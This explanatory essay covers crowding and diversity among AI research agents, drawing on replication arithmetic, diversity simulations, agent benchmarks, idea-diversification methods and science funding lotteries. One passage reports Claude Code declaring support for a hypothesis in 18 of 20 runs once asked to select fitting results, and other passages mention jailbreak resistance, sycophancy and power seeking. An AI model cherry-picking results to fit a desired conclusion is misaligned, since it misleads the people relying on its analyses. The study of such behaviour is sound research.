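Repeated attempts can also serve as replication. Suppose one candidate gene in ten really affects a disease, and an experiment detects a real effect 80% of the time but reports a false one 5% of the time. After one positive result, the chance that the effect is real is

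0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045) = 64%.

A second positive result from an independent team raises it to 97%. A rule against duplicating work would leave everyone at 64%.

This benefit depends on the attempts being independent, though. The second positive result raises the chance only to 75% if two copies of a model make the same attempt half the time, and leaves it at 64% if they always do.

### How accurate does the prior have to be?

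Suppose exactly one of three genes causes a disease, and the gene that the agents rank first is the right one with probability q. An agent working on the right gene has a chance s of proving it. Putting all twelve agents on the favourite is better than putting four on each gene only if

q > (1 − (1 − s)⁴) / (1 − (1 − s)¹²).

The faster returns diminish, the more accurate the prior has to be. When s is 0.02, the favourite has to be right 36% of the time, which is barely better than picking a gene at random. That rises to 63% when s is 0.20 and 94% when s is 0.50.

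An uneven division of agents can do better than either extreme. If s is 0.20 and the favourite is right 63% of the time, putting every agent on the favourite succeeds 59% of the time, and so does dividing them evenly. Putting eight agents on the favourite and two on each of the others succeeds 66% of the time. So even a fairly accurate ranking seldom justifies ignoring every alternative.

Here q is how often the model's favourite turns out to be right, not how confident the model is. There is little direct evidence about q for research directions. Bao and colleagues found that models' ratings of hypotheses agreed only weakly with scientists' ratings, and that language models do worst in fields with many competing approaches and changing theories. Concentration is therefore probably harder to justify in social science than in a field with settled methods. But scientists' ratings are opinions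 too, and a better test would compare models' ratings with experimental results.

### Can a varied group beat a group of the best?

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, give the best-known formal argument for diversity. In the paper's simulation, a team of randomly chosen problem solvers typically beat a team of the best individual performers.

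Grim, Singer and colleagues, in *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, replicated a version of it. The problem is to find a high value on a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random value from 1 to 100. Each agent has three different step sizes between 1 and 12. An agent with steps (4, 12, 5) looks four points ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then does the same with twelve and five, and repeats the cycle until no step finds a higher value. In a group, the next agent starts where the last one stopped, and the search ends when no agent can improve on the current point.

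Over 1,000 runs, groups of nine random agents reached an average value of 94.82, compared with 92.53 for the nine best agents. The random group did better in 97.6% of runs. The best agents did worse as a group because they were too similar. On one landscape, all nine used steps of 4 and 12, and the group had only five different step sizes. Nine random agents would have about eleven of the twelve possible sizes, so they would get stuck in fewer places.

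Hong and Page also offered a theorem, which the mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) argues in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* is false as stated and trivial once corrected. The original version fails if two points can have the same value. The corrected version assumes that the best agent sometimes fails alone, that all the agents together always succeed, and that many copies of one agent do no better than a single copy. These assumptions almost immediately imply that the full group beats any number of copies of the best agent.

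Thompson considers the assumption about copies artificial, because people who paint a house together don't all paint the same wall. The assumption is less artificial for AI agents, although copies of a language model do vary, and someone could assign each copy a different part of the task.

Thompson also argues that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness, not diversity. Hong and Page measured the diversity of two agents by how many positions they differed in. When Thompson built groups with the highest possible diversity by this measure, they did worse than the median random group.

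This is a fair objection to the rating, but it doesn't settle whether variety helps. The rating treats (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, although they contain the same steps. In a run that Thompson describes, with step sizes up to 20, the ten best agents scored 120 for diversity and ten random agents scored 131, out of a possible 135. But the two groups differed much more in the step sizes available to them. The best agents listed had 10 of the 20 step sizes between them, and the random ones had 19.

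More seriously, Grim and colleagues point out that the "best" agents in the simulation aren't experts. Values on the ring are random, so performance on one ring barely predicts performance on another. When they made the landscape smoother, so that nearby points had similar values, high performance carried over much better from one landscape to the next, and groups of the best agents beat random groups. Random groups regained the advantage when agents could use a larger range of step sizes. When group members searched simultaneously instead of taking turns, mixtures of experts and random agents did especially well.

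In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) replicated Hong and Page's models and concluded that they can't reliably show whether or when diversity beats ability. Evidence from real groups is also mixed. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* cites earlier studies in which diversity mattered more for estimating quantities, while ability tended to matter more for difficult technical or mathematical problems.

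A stronger language model is usually better at many kinds of problem. This resembles the smoother landscapes, so Hong and Page's result is a poor reason to replace capable agents with weaker ones. But the crowding argument is about whether to add more copies of a good agent or add other agents that are about as good but search differently. Here the simulation does favour variety, because another copy with the same three steps can't improve on the point where the first one stopped.

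### Should agents avoid one another's paths?

Hong and Page's agents pass a single solution around, whereas scientists mostly choose their own approaches. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) models this choice as movement across a landscape of possible approaches to a topic, with height representing scientific significance. Followers prefer approaches that others have already tried, and mavericks avoid them. Mavericks made more progress than followers, and adding some mavericks to a community of followers helped. If this result held generally, telling every agent to avoid whatever the others have done would be a simple remedy for crowding.

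*Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) identifies errors behind Weisberg and Muldoon's conclusions and argues that deliberately seeking new approaches need not be the best strategy. It also examines more complex landscapes and finds reasons to doubt that learning from others helps there.

In *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, Thoma (2015) points out that Weisberg and Muldoon's model implies everyone should be a maverick, so it doesn't support a division of labour. She attributes this to implausible modelling choices. In her own model, a community benefits from having some scientists who explore and others who follow up what the explorers find, provided the scientists are not too inflexible or ignorant.

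Whether agents should avoid areas that others have explored depends on how well success in one place predicts success nearby. If one gene in a biological pathway matters, its neighbours become better candidates, and agents that avoid the pathway because someone has already worked on it would waste this information. When results vary very irregularly between similar options, one success is less useful for predicting others. But a learned prior is also less likely to be accurate in that case, because experience with old problems is a poor guide to new ones.

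### A test on machine-learning competitions

*What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2025) tested whether diversity helps AI agents themselves. It analysed 11,000 runs by agents using six models on MLE-bench, a set of 75 tasks from the competition website Kaggle. In each task, an agent builds a machine-learning system for a given dataset and earns a medal if it scores well enough against the human competitors.

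Each agent began a task by drafting up to five ideas. Audran-Reiss and colleagues recorded the type of machine-learning model that each idea proposed, such as a decision tree or a transformer, and calculated the entropy of these types in bits. The entropy is 0 if every idea uses the same type, and 2 if four types are equally common. Entropy correlated at 0.57 with the proportion of attempts that won a medal.

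The correlation between idea diversity and medals can't show that diversity caused the success, because better models may have both more varied ideas and more skill. The agents fell into two groups, with those using o3 or one of two gpt-oss models winning more medals than those using Llama Maverick, Devstral or CWM. The stronger group averaged 3.5 different types among its first five ideas, compared with 2.8 for the weaker group.

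For this reason, the researchers also ran a controlled experiment with one model, DeepSeek R1, on 22 tasks. Each agent could see its earlier ideas for the task. The normal instructions told it to vary them and to move from simple to more advanced solutions. The low-diversity instructions dropped both requests and asked for similar ideas. With the low-diversity instructions, the share of tasks on which an agent tried no more than two types rose from about 40% to 70%.

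| | Normal instructions | Low-diversity instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Medal rate, greedy search | 45.5% | 38.6% |
| Medal rate, tree search | 47.0% | 38.6% |
| Valid submissions, greedy search | 98% | 92% |
| Valid submissions, tree search | 98% | 90% |

Greedy search always builds on the best solution so far, while the tree search also explores other branches.

About half of the fall in medals came from two tasks on converting written text into its spoken form. The low-diversity agents kept trying to use a language model called T5, failed to make it work and ran out of time. The normal agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other ideas to try. Diversity helped largely by giving the agent alternatives when it couldn't carry out a method. Head-to-head ratings of the agents' scores fit this explanation, since they imply that the normal agent would win only about 51% of comparisons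 under greedy search and 55% under tree search.

The experiment changed more than diversity, because the low-diversity agents' prompt also lacked the instruction to attempt more advanced solutions. Audran-Reiss and colleagues acknowledge that changing the prompt may have had side effects. They also expect implementation failures to matter less as agents become better programmers, which would make diversity less valuable as protection against these failures. They think it may then matter more as a way to explore possible solutions.

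Choosing a research direction differs from these Kaggle tasks, which supply the question, the data and a score. An agent working on them can't pick an unimportant problem, and it learns within hours if an idea has failed. The experiment also varied the ideas within one agent's run, but crowding depends on how much ideas vary between copies of an agent.

### When different methods give the same answer

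Agents can also reach the same result by different methods, which is usually a good sign. In the immigration study described earlier, Alizadeh and colleagues found that two coding agents used varied methods but reached results broadly consistent with those of human teams. The share of statistical models that showed no clear effect was 77% for Claude Code, 61% for Codex and 59% for a sample of twenty human teams. Neither agent's estimates differed detectably from the human ones on attitudes to jobs, unemployment and income differences.

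The agents' methods did converge somewhat, however. The researchers compared pairs of statistical models by dividing the number of analytical decisions they shared by the number that appeared in either. The median was 0.70 for two models built by Codex, compared with about 0.45 for two built by humans or two built by Claude Code. Both agents also rarely included Eastern Europe (in 5% and 10% of runs), whereas 25% of the human teams did. The agents' agreement is therefore good evidence that the result doesn't depend on the choice of estimator, but weak evidence that it holds in Eastern Europe.

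Agreement on a conclusion can also come from the instructions. When the researchers asked Claude Code to select results that best fitted the hypothesis, the number of runs in which it declared support for the hypothesis rose from 2 out of 20 to 18, although the estimates barely changed. For Codex, the number rose only from 3 to 5. Someone who read only Claude Code's conclusions might mistake the 18 agreeing analyses for strong evidence.

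In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) examined how agreement changes with more data. They trained many small neural networks, not language models, to learn laws of motion. The networks had the same design but different random starting weights, and each could build a theory from 172 mathematical terms. The researchers classified a theory as Hamiltonian if it added kinetic and potential energy, and as Lagrangian if it subtracted one from the other. Physicists use both approaches.

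More than 90% of the networks learned a Hamiltonian theory on the simplest systems, a spring and a pendulum. As the researchers added harder systems, such as orbits and relativistic springs, the networks switched to Lagrangian theories and used fewer terms. Some networks that failed on a simple system succeeded after training on harder ones, so an early failure was not always a good reason to discard a network.

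The networks' theories converged as they received more data, as one would hope for real scientists. But the networks had also agreed strongly at the start, on a kind of theory they later abandoned. Their final agreement may also be partly due to the form of the data. Fu and colleagues supplied positions and velocities, which a Lagrangian can use directly, whereas a Hamiltonian needs momenta. They mention this as one reason for the switch.

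### How to tell whether agreement is earned

An organisation whose agents all favour gene A could ask four questions.

1. **Do agents with different starting points agree?** Run agents with other models, reading and instructions, without letting them see one another's choices. If the preference for gene A disappears, it probably came from something the original copies shared.

2. **Could the evidence have shown that they were wrong?** Agreement after several experiments that might have ruled out gene A is worth much more than agreement on a ranking nobody has tested. The experiments should also differ in their methods, since one faulty assay could mislead every agent.

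3. **How often have the model's favourites succeeded?** Ask it to rank directions whose results appeared after its training data ended, and compare its top choices with a random selection from the same list. The list has to include neglected directions that somebody has since tried, or the test will favour popular ones.

4. **What do the extra agents add?** Even if gene A is the best candidate, too many agents may be working on it. In the earlier example with three directions, the last six of twelve agents add only 0.19 to the chance of solving the best one. They would have a 0.62 chance of solving the second direction, so the first is crowded even though the agents ranked it correctly.

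## Which methods make a population of agents more diverse?

If too many agents are pursuing one direction, an organisation can change what it asks them, where they start, how they search, which of their ideas it accepts, or which models they run on. The options get more expensive roughly in that order.

### Changing the prompt

Raising the temperature is the simplest method, but *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (Ibrahim, Azad and Baten, 2026) concludes from earlier work that this often makes answers worse or less faithful to the instructions.

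Giving agents different personas is nearly as easy. A designer might tell one agent that it is a cautious statistician and another that it is a young cell biologist. But an agent with a new persona can still rank gene A first, and personas did not stop the isolated agents in Liu and colleagues' cancer experiment from duplicating one another's findings.

Zhang and colleagues proposed Verbalized Sampling as a remedy for typicality bias. The method prompts a model for several answers at once, with a probability for each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of requesting five jokes about coffee and their probabilities. Software then draws one answer at random according to those probabilities, because models are bad at making random draws. If every copy listed the four candidate genes with the base model's probabilities, the draw would undo the sharpening from preference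 training. An agent that instead took the most probable idea on its list would still choose gene A.

Zhang and colleagues report that Verbalized Sampling made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting did. But the benefit may come mostly from asking for several ideas, not from asking for their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for many answers to simple questions. With up to 50 answers, GPT-4o reached 90% coverage when asked for a plain list and 84% when the list had to include probabilities. Llama 8B reached 89% and 90%. The original Verbalized Sampling prompt did worse, at 69% for GPT-4o and 79% for Llama. The reason seems to be that it was placed in the system message, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question, because a plain request placed there did no better.

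Ibrahim and colleagues tested a request that refers to the other copies. It tells each copy to make its answer stand out from others that the same task might produce, without showing it any of them. Their stronger method adds a planning step:

1. The model reads the task and names five broad and distinct directions for answers.
2. Software divides the work equally, so a pool of 150 answers has 30 from each direction.
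3. Each call to the model receives one direction along with the request to stand out. The calls run in parallel and do not see one another's answers.

They compared this with two-round methods, in which the model first produces a pool of answers and then produces new ones intended to differ from some of them. The tasks were short stories, slogans and unusual uses for everyday objects. The table shows how much each method raised the average cosine distance between answers, relative to independent calls prompted only for something novel and appropriate.

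| Method | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tokens used by GPT-5.4, relative to independent calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request to stand out | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.1 times |
| Five planned directions and the request | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 1.6 times |
| Best method that shows peers' earlier answers | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 3.7 times |

Planning matched or beat showing earlier answers on average distance between answers, at less than half the cost for GPT-5.4. But average distance is a weak test for duplicates. If answers are split equally among five directions, only 19% of pairs share a direction, so the average can rise a lot even if the answers within each direction are as repetitive as before. When Ibrahim and colleagues measured the distance from each answer to its nearest neighbour, the methods that showed peers' earlier answers did best.

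One variant showed every copy the same three earlier answers. Telling the copies to differ from those answers made the pool's answers spread less evenly over regions of meaning than showing the three answers alone. Copies that avoid the same examples can all end up at the same second choice, like the twelve agents who all leave gene A for gene B.

The request to stand out raised the automatic quality scores, but no people rated the answers. The slogan score is questionable because it rewards phrases that other slogans don't use, so it partly measures diversity again. When the researchers excluded the slogans, the request still raised the scores, but planned directions without the request no longer did so reliably.

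The main weakness for research is that the five directions come from the model's own prior. The planning call also ran at a temperature of zero, which removes most of the randomness. Two organisations that used the same model and prompt would probably get nearly the same directions.

### Giving agents different starts

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, Anthropic, April 2026) tested different starting points on an actual research problem. Teams of nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 were asked how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents designed and ran their own experiments, and shared findings and code. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would with correct labels.

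The agents in one team received no starting direction and soon concentrated on a few methods, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. In the other team, each agent got a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings or giving some of the data more weight. That team kept exploring a wider range of methods and scored 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and scored 0.23.

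Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) adds that the undirected team still scored almost three times as high as the humans, or a little under 0.69. Convergence slowed the agents considerably but didn't stop their progress.

Specific starting points worked much worse than vague ones. When Claude wrote a large pool of detailed ideas in advance, the pool was heavily skewed towards self-training. Further rounds of sampling and debate reduced the skew but did not remove it. The agents also wasted computation on ideas that sounded good but didn't work, which they would otherwise have dropped after early bad results. Wen and colleagues drew these lessons from development runs and did not test them at full scale.

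The main comparison used only one team per condition. Agents within a team read one another's findings, so the nine agents are not independent tests. The gain may also be specific to the models and data. When the researchers applied one of the team's best ideas to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the improvement was within noise.

A larger test in August found no lasting benefit from giving agents different starting ideas. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents train a small model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Seven teams received no human idea, seven received one idea shared by all five agents, and seven received five different ideas.

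The researchers sorted the agents' methods into eight families and measured their entropy. Teams with five different ideas started at 1.9 bits, equivalent to 3.7 equally common families, while teams with a shared idea started at 1.5 bits, or 2.8 families. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, or 1.3 families. Teams with no human idea finished with the highest entropy, but the difference was within the margin of error.

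The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflicting results. The later one used a newer model, a different problem and detailed ideas instead of vague directions. Its agents had to try their assigned idea first but could then abandon it. They also saw a leaderboard of every method, so an agent had good reason to switch once another family of methods took the lead.

The agents may have been right to converge in some cases. In the main jailbreak experiment, they switched to a different kind of training once it performed better, which suggests that they were responding to results. On sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users instead of telling them the truth, 98% of the methods followed one well-known published approach. The agents had all read the same survey of earlier research, so it is hard to know whether they would have favored that approach as strongly if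 they had read something else.

Giving each agent different literature could make a population more diverse, but changing a few papers may not be enough. Si and colleagues' agent repeated itself heavily even though each prompt contained a random selection of papers. Removing too much shared reading could also make the agents perform worse. In a single pair of sycophancy runs, removing the survey cut the improvement from 29.4% of the maximum possible to 20.7%.

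### Protecting variety during the search

Giving agents different starting points can't keep them diverse for long if they all then build on the best result so far. Evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly modify candidate solutions and keep the better ones, had this problem long before language models did.

MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015, keeps the best item of each kind instead of the best items overall. A designer first chooses two or more features, which for research ideas might be the biological pathway and the type of experiment. These features define a grid in which each cell holds at most one idea. The algorithm picks an idea from the grid, changes it, scores the new version and finds the cell where it belongs. It keeps the new version if that cell is empty or holds an idea with a lower score. A mediocre idea about a neglected pathway survives because it doesn't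 have to compete with better ideas about popular ones.

How well the grid works depends on which features the designer chooses. If they are the length of the proposal and the number of figures, every cell could hold a version of the same experiment. Filling the grid also takes many evaluations, which is reasonable when a program can score an idea in seconds but not when each score requires a month of laboratory work.

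Another approach divides the population into *islands* that evolve separately. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs to solve mathematical problems, prompts the model with programs from only one island at a time, so a strong program on one island can't immediately displace everything on the others. Periodically, the system clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island. AlphaEvolve combines islands with ideas from MAP-Elites.

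Islands delay the spread of good results as well as bad ones. On EinsteinArena, they would probably have slowed the agents' switch to the better arrangement of spheres. Separation also can't stop islands from converging if the same model proposes the changes on all of them.

*Fitness sharing* leaves the population together but makes similar ideas divide their score. If idea i has a score of f_i, its shared score is

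f_i / Σ_j max(0, 1 − d_ij/σ),

where d_ij is the distance between ideas i and j, and σ is the distance beyond which they no longer count as neighbours. The sum includes the idea itself. Suppose three nearly identical ideas each score 9 and a distinct idea scores 5. Each of the three has a sum of about 3, so their shared scores are 3, while the distinct idea keeps its 5 and moves to the top. If the algorithm chooses ideas to develop in proportion to their scores, the three similar ideas get 64% of its attention instead of 84%.

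This is the same rule as splitting credit equally among scientists, which brought the twelve agents in the earlier example close to the best division. But a good idea with many copies can rank below a much worse one. If ten identical ideas each score 9, each has a shared score of 0.9 and ranks below an unrelated idea that scores 1. The algorithm therefore needs to protect at least one copy of its best idea. It also needs a good measure of distance, or an agent could avoid the penalty by describing the same experiment in different words.

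Wen and colleagues object that evolutionary search uses only an idea's score, not the reason for it. If an experiment fails because of a bad training setting, evolutionary search may discard the whole direction, whereas an agent can read the training logs, fix the setting and rerun the experiment. This objection is weaker if agents diagnose failures before submitting scores, so an organisation could combine a grid or islands with agents that troubleshoot their own experiments.

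### Choosing a varied set of proposals

Organisations can also let agents repeat themselves and then choose a varied set from what they propose. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* introduces a system called DivAlign that does this for a community of human researchers. It has four stages:

1. A model builds a profile of each researcher from their biography and publications, including the tools and datasets they have created and the problems their papers leave open.
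2. The model proposes five directions for each researcher.
3. It scores each direction for whether the researcher could carry it out, could judge the relevant literature critically and would learn something new. The average is the direction's fit, A.
4. Software picks one direction per researcher, at each step taking the available option with the highest value of A − 0.2s, where s is the option's similarity to the closest direction already in the set.

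Suppose a researcher has one option with a fit of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.7 to a direction a colleague already has, and another with a fit of 0.77 and a similarity of 0.3. The first scores 0.66 and the second 0.71, so the researcher gets the second.

In a test with 95 AI researchers, this rule cut the average similarity between a direction and its nearest neighbour to 0.608, from 0.663 when everyone got their best-fitting option. The Vendi score rose by about 10%, while average fit fell only from 0.774 to 0.773.

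The negligible loss of fit means less than it seems to, because the fit score barely distinguishes the options. When a second model rescored all the directions, its top-scoring direction matched the first model's for only 29 of the 95 researchers, compared with about 19 expected from choosing at random among five options. No researcher carried out any of the directions, so it's unclear whether the system gave up anything of value.

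Sixteen AI researchers compared DivAlign's sets with a simpler system's and more often preferred DivAlign's for breadth, distinctness and quality. But the simpler system also lacked the detailed profiles and produced only one idea per person, so this result can't be credited to the selection rule alone.

Using a more capable model to generate the directions did not make them more diverse. When everyone got their best-fitting option, nearest-neighbour similarity rose from 0.663 with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.689 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. DivAlign's selection rule lowered the Sonnet figure to 0.620, almost as low as with Haiku.

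DivAlign relies on differences between people, which identical copies of an agent lack. If every agent has the same tools and history, each direction fits all of them equally well. DivAlign can still use its penalty for similarity to pick twelve varied directions for twelve copies, but something has to assign a direction to each copy.

### Using different models

An organisation can also run several model families. The benefit depends on how much their priors differ. In Tang and Yang's data, drawing ideas from different models closed only about two-fifths of the gap with human papers.

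Mixing models can be worthwhile even when the second model is weaker. Suppose exactly one gene causes a disease, with a 50% chance that it is gene A and a 25% chance that it is gene B. Agents running on the stronger model all choose gene A, and each has a 20% chance of proving the case if A is right. With twelve of these agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is 47%. Replacing four of them with agents on a weaker model that choose gene B, and are half as likely to prove a correct case, raises the chance to 50%. But if the weaker agents also choose gene A, the chance falls to 44%. So a company should check whether a second model chooses different directions before paying for it, since knowing who developed the model is little help in predicting this.

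The best model for producing varied answers may also depend on the prompt. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* therefore trains a router, a program that selects a model for each prompt.

Training a model to be more diverse costs even more. Ibrahim and colleagues describe methods that teach models to prefer answers that are rare and good, but these are less accessible to organisations that rent a closed model and can't change its weights. *PRISM* (2026) trains a model to give varied answers on demand. Varied answers are useful in reinforcement learning because a model learns little about alternatives from its rewards if all its attempts are versions of the same solution. In mathematics and coding, *PRISM* kept attempts diverse during reinforcement learning and avoided the collapse seen after standard fine-tuning.

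Those tasks have answers that a program can check, and the variety is in how the model solves a given problem. A model could learn ten ways to prove a theorem and still always choose the same theorem to prove.

### Testing whether the new directions pay

All these methods spread agents over directions that at least one of the models can already generate. A candidate that no model lists, like gene D, has to come from outside the models.

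Outside ideas do not always improve performance. Chen and colleagues found similar performance in 30 runs that started from an experienced researcher's idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own. These were well-studied problems with public benchmarks, where the agents could find plenty of good ideas in the literature. A human idea might help more on a problem with little published work.

Variety can also produce false successes. If an organisation tests 150 worthless ideas and each score has an independent random error, the best-scoring idea will look better than it is by about 2.6 standard deviations of that error. Near-copies of one idea may share some of their errors, so they give fewer independent chances of a high score by luck. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that very high diversity in a model's responses means random and unhelpful text, so a rising diversity score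 alone is not evidence of progress.

A fair test of a diversity method would give two populations the same total budget, counting planning and discarded ideas, and use the method in only one. The organisation would then retest the best results from both on new data. It should also compare the results of the last few agents to join the favourite direction with those of the first few on the new directions, because that shows whether moving more agents would help.

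Chen and colleagues' experiment with a novelty filter shows why the retest matters. Agents could train a model with a new method only if another model rated it surprising enough. The winning methods became much more novel, with scores rising from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking, a model's tendency to take harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage. On the benchmarks the agents were optimising for, the filtered runs beat the ordinary run for sycophancy and matched it for power seeking. In a separate audit, which the agents had not optimised for, the novel method was far safer than the ordinary one on power seeking, but on sycophancy it was worse than the ordinary one and only slightly better than no training.

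## Do funding lotteries and research portfolios counter herding?

Varied proposals do little good if funders keep choosing the same kind. Science funders have long had this problem, and some now choose partly by chance. In a *partial lottery*, reviewers remove the weak proposals and a random draw picks the winners from the rest. Funders can also treat the whole budget as a *portfolio* and consider how well the projects complement one another, instead of judging each one alone.

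### How a partial lottery works

Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, proposed the following procedure for the US National Institutes of Health:

1. Each researcher enters at most one proposal per draw.
2. Reviewers decide whether a proposal is good enough to fund. They don't rank the ones that are.
3. A computer puts the eligible proposals in random order and funds them until the money runs out.
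4. Eligible proposals that lose can enter the next draw, four months later.

Fang and Casadevall suggest that if there is money for 10% of proposals, 20% to 30% might qualify for the lottery, which would give each qualifying proposal a one-third to one-half chance of funding.

Funders hold lotteries at different stages of selection. In the Volkswagen Foundation's "Experiment!" scheme, staff shortlisted 80 to 120 applications, a jury picked the best 15 to 20, and a further draw then included all the eligible applications. The Swiss National Science Foundation uses a lottery only for proposals right at the funding line. A German foundation for higher education holds the lottery first and peer review afterwards.

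### Three arguments that are easy to confuse

Avin (2018), in *Mavericks and Lotteries*, notes that researchers in several fields independently arrived at the idea of funding lotteries. This may be why supporters often fail to distinguish between three arguments for lotteries, only one of which concerns herding.

**Reviewers can't rank good proposals reliably.** Fang and Casadevall looked at grants that had scored in the top fifth of applications, and found that the scores predicted later productivity barely better than chance. They accept that reviewers can spot infeasible or badly conceived proposals. In *Silicon Reviewers*, Renganathan, Mumtaz and Nagaraj put agreement between reviewers at about 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and say that different reviewers would reverse a quarter of funding decisions. If the ranking is mostly noise, funders would save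 money and be more honest by drawing lots. But noise doesn't push everyone towards the same topics, so this argument for lotteries isn't about herding.

**Writing proposals wastes effort.** Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, model grant applications as a contest in which researchers give up research time to write stronger proposals. If reviewers judge perfectly, the researcher with the weakest winning idea will spend effort worth almost as much as the whole project, because with less effort they would lose to the researcher with the next-best idea. Everyone with a better idea has to write an equally strong proposal, although a good idea makes this easier.

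A lottery lowers the standard a proposal must meet, but meeting it brings only a chance of funding, so researchers put less effort into each proposal. The table applies Gross and Bergstrom's illustrative numbers to a funder that can support 15% of researchers. Project values range from 0.25 to 1, and the last column adds a private reward of 0.25 for winning, such as prestige.

| Who qualifies | Average value of a funded project | Research lost to writing, per grant | Net gain | Net gain if winning also brings prestige |
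|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15%, all funded | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| Top 45%, one in three funded | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.09 |

In the model, the lottery funds weaker projects but leaves science better off. The model's parameters don't come from data, so only the direction of this effect matters. Each project has a fixed value regardless of how many other people are working on the same thing, so the model can't describe crowding.

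The argument for lotteries that concerns herding is that reviewers favour familiar work. If they mark down novel work, as Boudreau and colleagues found, funding proposals strictly by rank will keep money going to established topics. Fang and Casadevall mention this only briefly, as part of the ninth of the ten benefits they list, and say the main advantage of a lottery is fairness to applicants.

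A partial lottery can remove only part of this bias, because the same reviewers decide what enters the draw. Suppose a funder can fund ten projects and receives 80 familiar proposals and 20 unusual ones of equal merit. If reviewers pass half of the familiar proposals but only a fifth of the unusual ones, the draw contains 40 familiar proposals and 4 unusual ones. On average, 0.9 of the ten funded projects would be unusual. That average would rise to two if every proposal entered the draw, and no unusual projects would be funded if reviewers ranked all the familiar proposals first.

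### Avin's simulation

Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* tested the herding argument by adding a funder to Weisberg and Muldoon's landscape. Each square in the landscape is a possible project, similar projects are close together, and higher squares are more significant research. Scientists receive grants of two to seven years. When a grant ends, the scientist tries to move to the highest neighbouring square, but has to compete with newcomers for money. Once a project is completed, repeating it has no significance. In a fuller version, a major discovery also lowers the value of similar projects and creates a new hill somewhere else.

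Peer review in the simulation funds the highest squares that reviewers can see. Reviewers can see only two squares beyond projects someone has already worked on, so anything further away gets no funding. The lottery ignores both height and visibility. Avin also tried a mixed system, "triage", which gives half the grants to the best visible projects and draws the other half at random from the invisible ones.

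Over 50 simulated years, the lottery produced more significant results than peer review on large landscapes (at least 100 × 100 possible projects). The lottery also did better when reviewers could see three squares, and the mixed system still did better than peer review when they could see four or five. An imaginary funder that knew every project's true value did best in the simpler version of the simulation, but on large landscapes in the fuller version it did about as well as the lottery. Choosing the most valuable projects helps less when each discovery reduces the value of nearby projects.

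The results favour random selection partly because of how Avin set up the competition. In the model, peer review can't fund a distant project however good it looks, whereas real reviewers only mark such projects down. The simulated scientists are all equally able, so the lottery never funds an incompetent one. Each result is also an average of only five runs.

For AI agents, the most important assumption is that newcomers start at random places on the landscape. Avin calls this unrealistic even for people, whose training and contacts influence what they propose. Random starts guarantee that the pool contains projects from all over the landscape, so the lottery only has to avoid filtering them out. If the newcomers were copies of one model, most of them might start on the same hill, and a random draw would then mostly select projects from that hill.

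### Have lotteries made topics more varied?

The Health Research Council of New Zealand was the first major funder to use a partial lottery, in 2013, for grants meant to encourage novel ideas. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, cites a survey in which applicants to this scheme favoured randomisation by about two to one. This result doesn't show how the lottery affected the research itself.

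For its first lottery, in 2017, the Volkswagen Foundation shortlisted 119 of 594 applications. The jury approved 17 directly, and 85 entered the draw. According to *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems*, an evaluation of the scheme found larger shares of women and early-career researchers among the grantees. Projects chosen by jury and by lottery did not differ in publications or patent applications. This result is encouraging for lotteries, but publication and patent counts don't measure whether the two groups covered different topics.

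The British Academy began drawing lots for its small research grants in 2022. The Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage increased their share of awards from 11% to 17% and their share of applications from 13% to 19%. Since both shares rose by six percentage points, most of the change probably came from who applied rather than from the draw. The share of awards outside Oxford, Cambridge and London rose only from 85% to 87%.

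Applications to a British Academy funding scheme that switched to partial randomisation rose from about 600 to over 1,100 in the latest round. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, compared the scheme with the Academy's fellowships to allow for trends that affected all of them. They estimate that the switch brought in about 500 more applicants a year. They mention a broader "diversity of ideas" only as a possible result of a larger pool.

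The SNSF's *Evaluation of the Unified Evaluation Procedure and standardised CV format* (2024) covers a Swiss procedure that introduced the draw together with individual voting and a nine-point scale, so the draw's effect is hard to isolate. That effect is likely to be small, because chance decides only the cases at the funding line.

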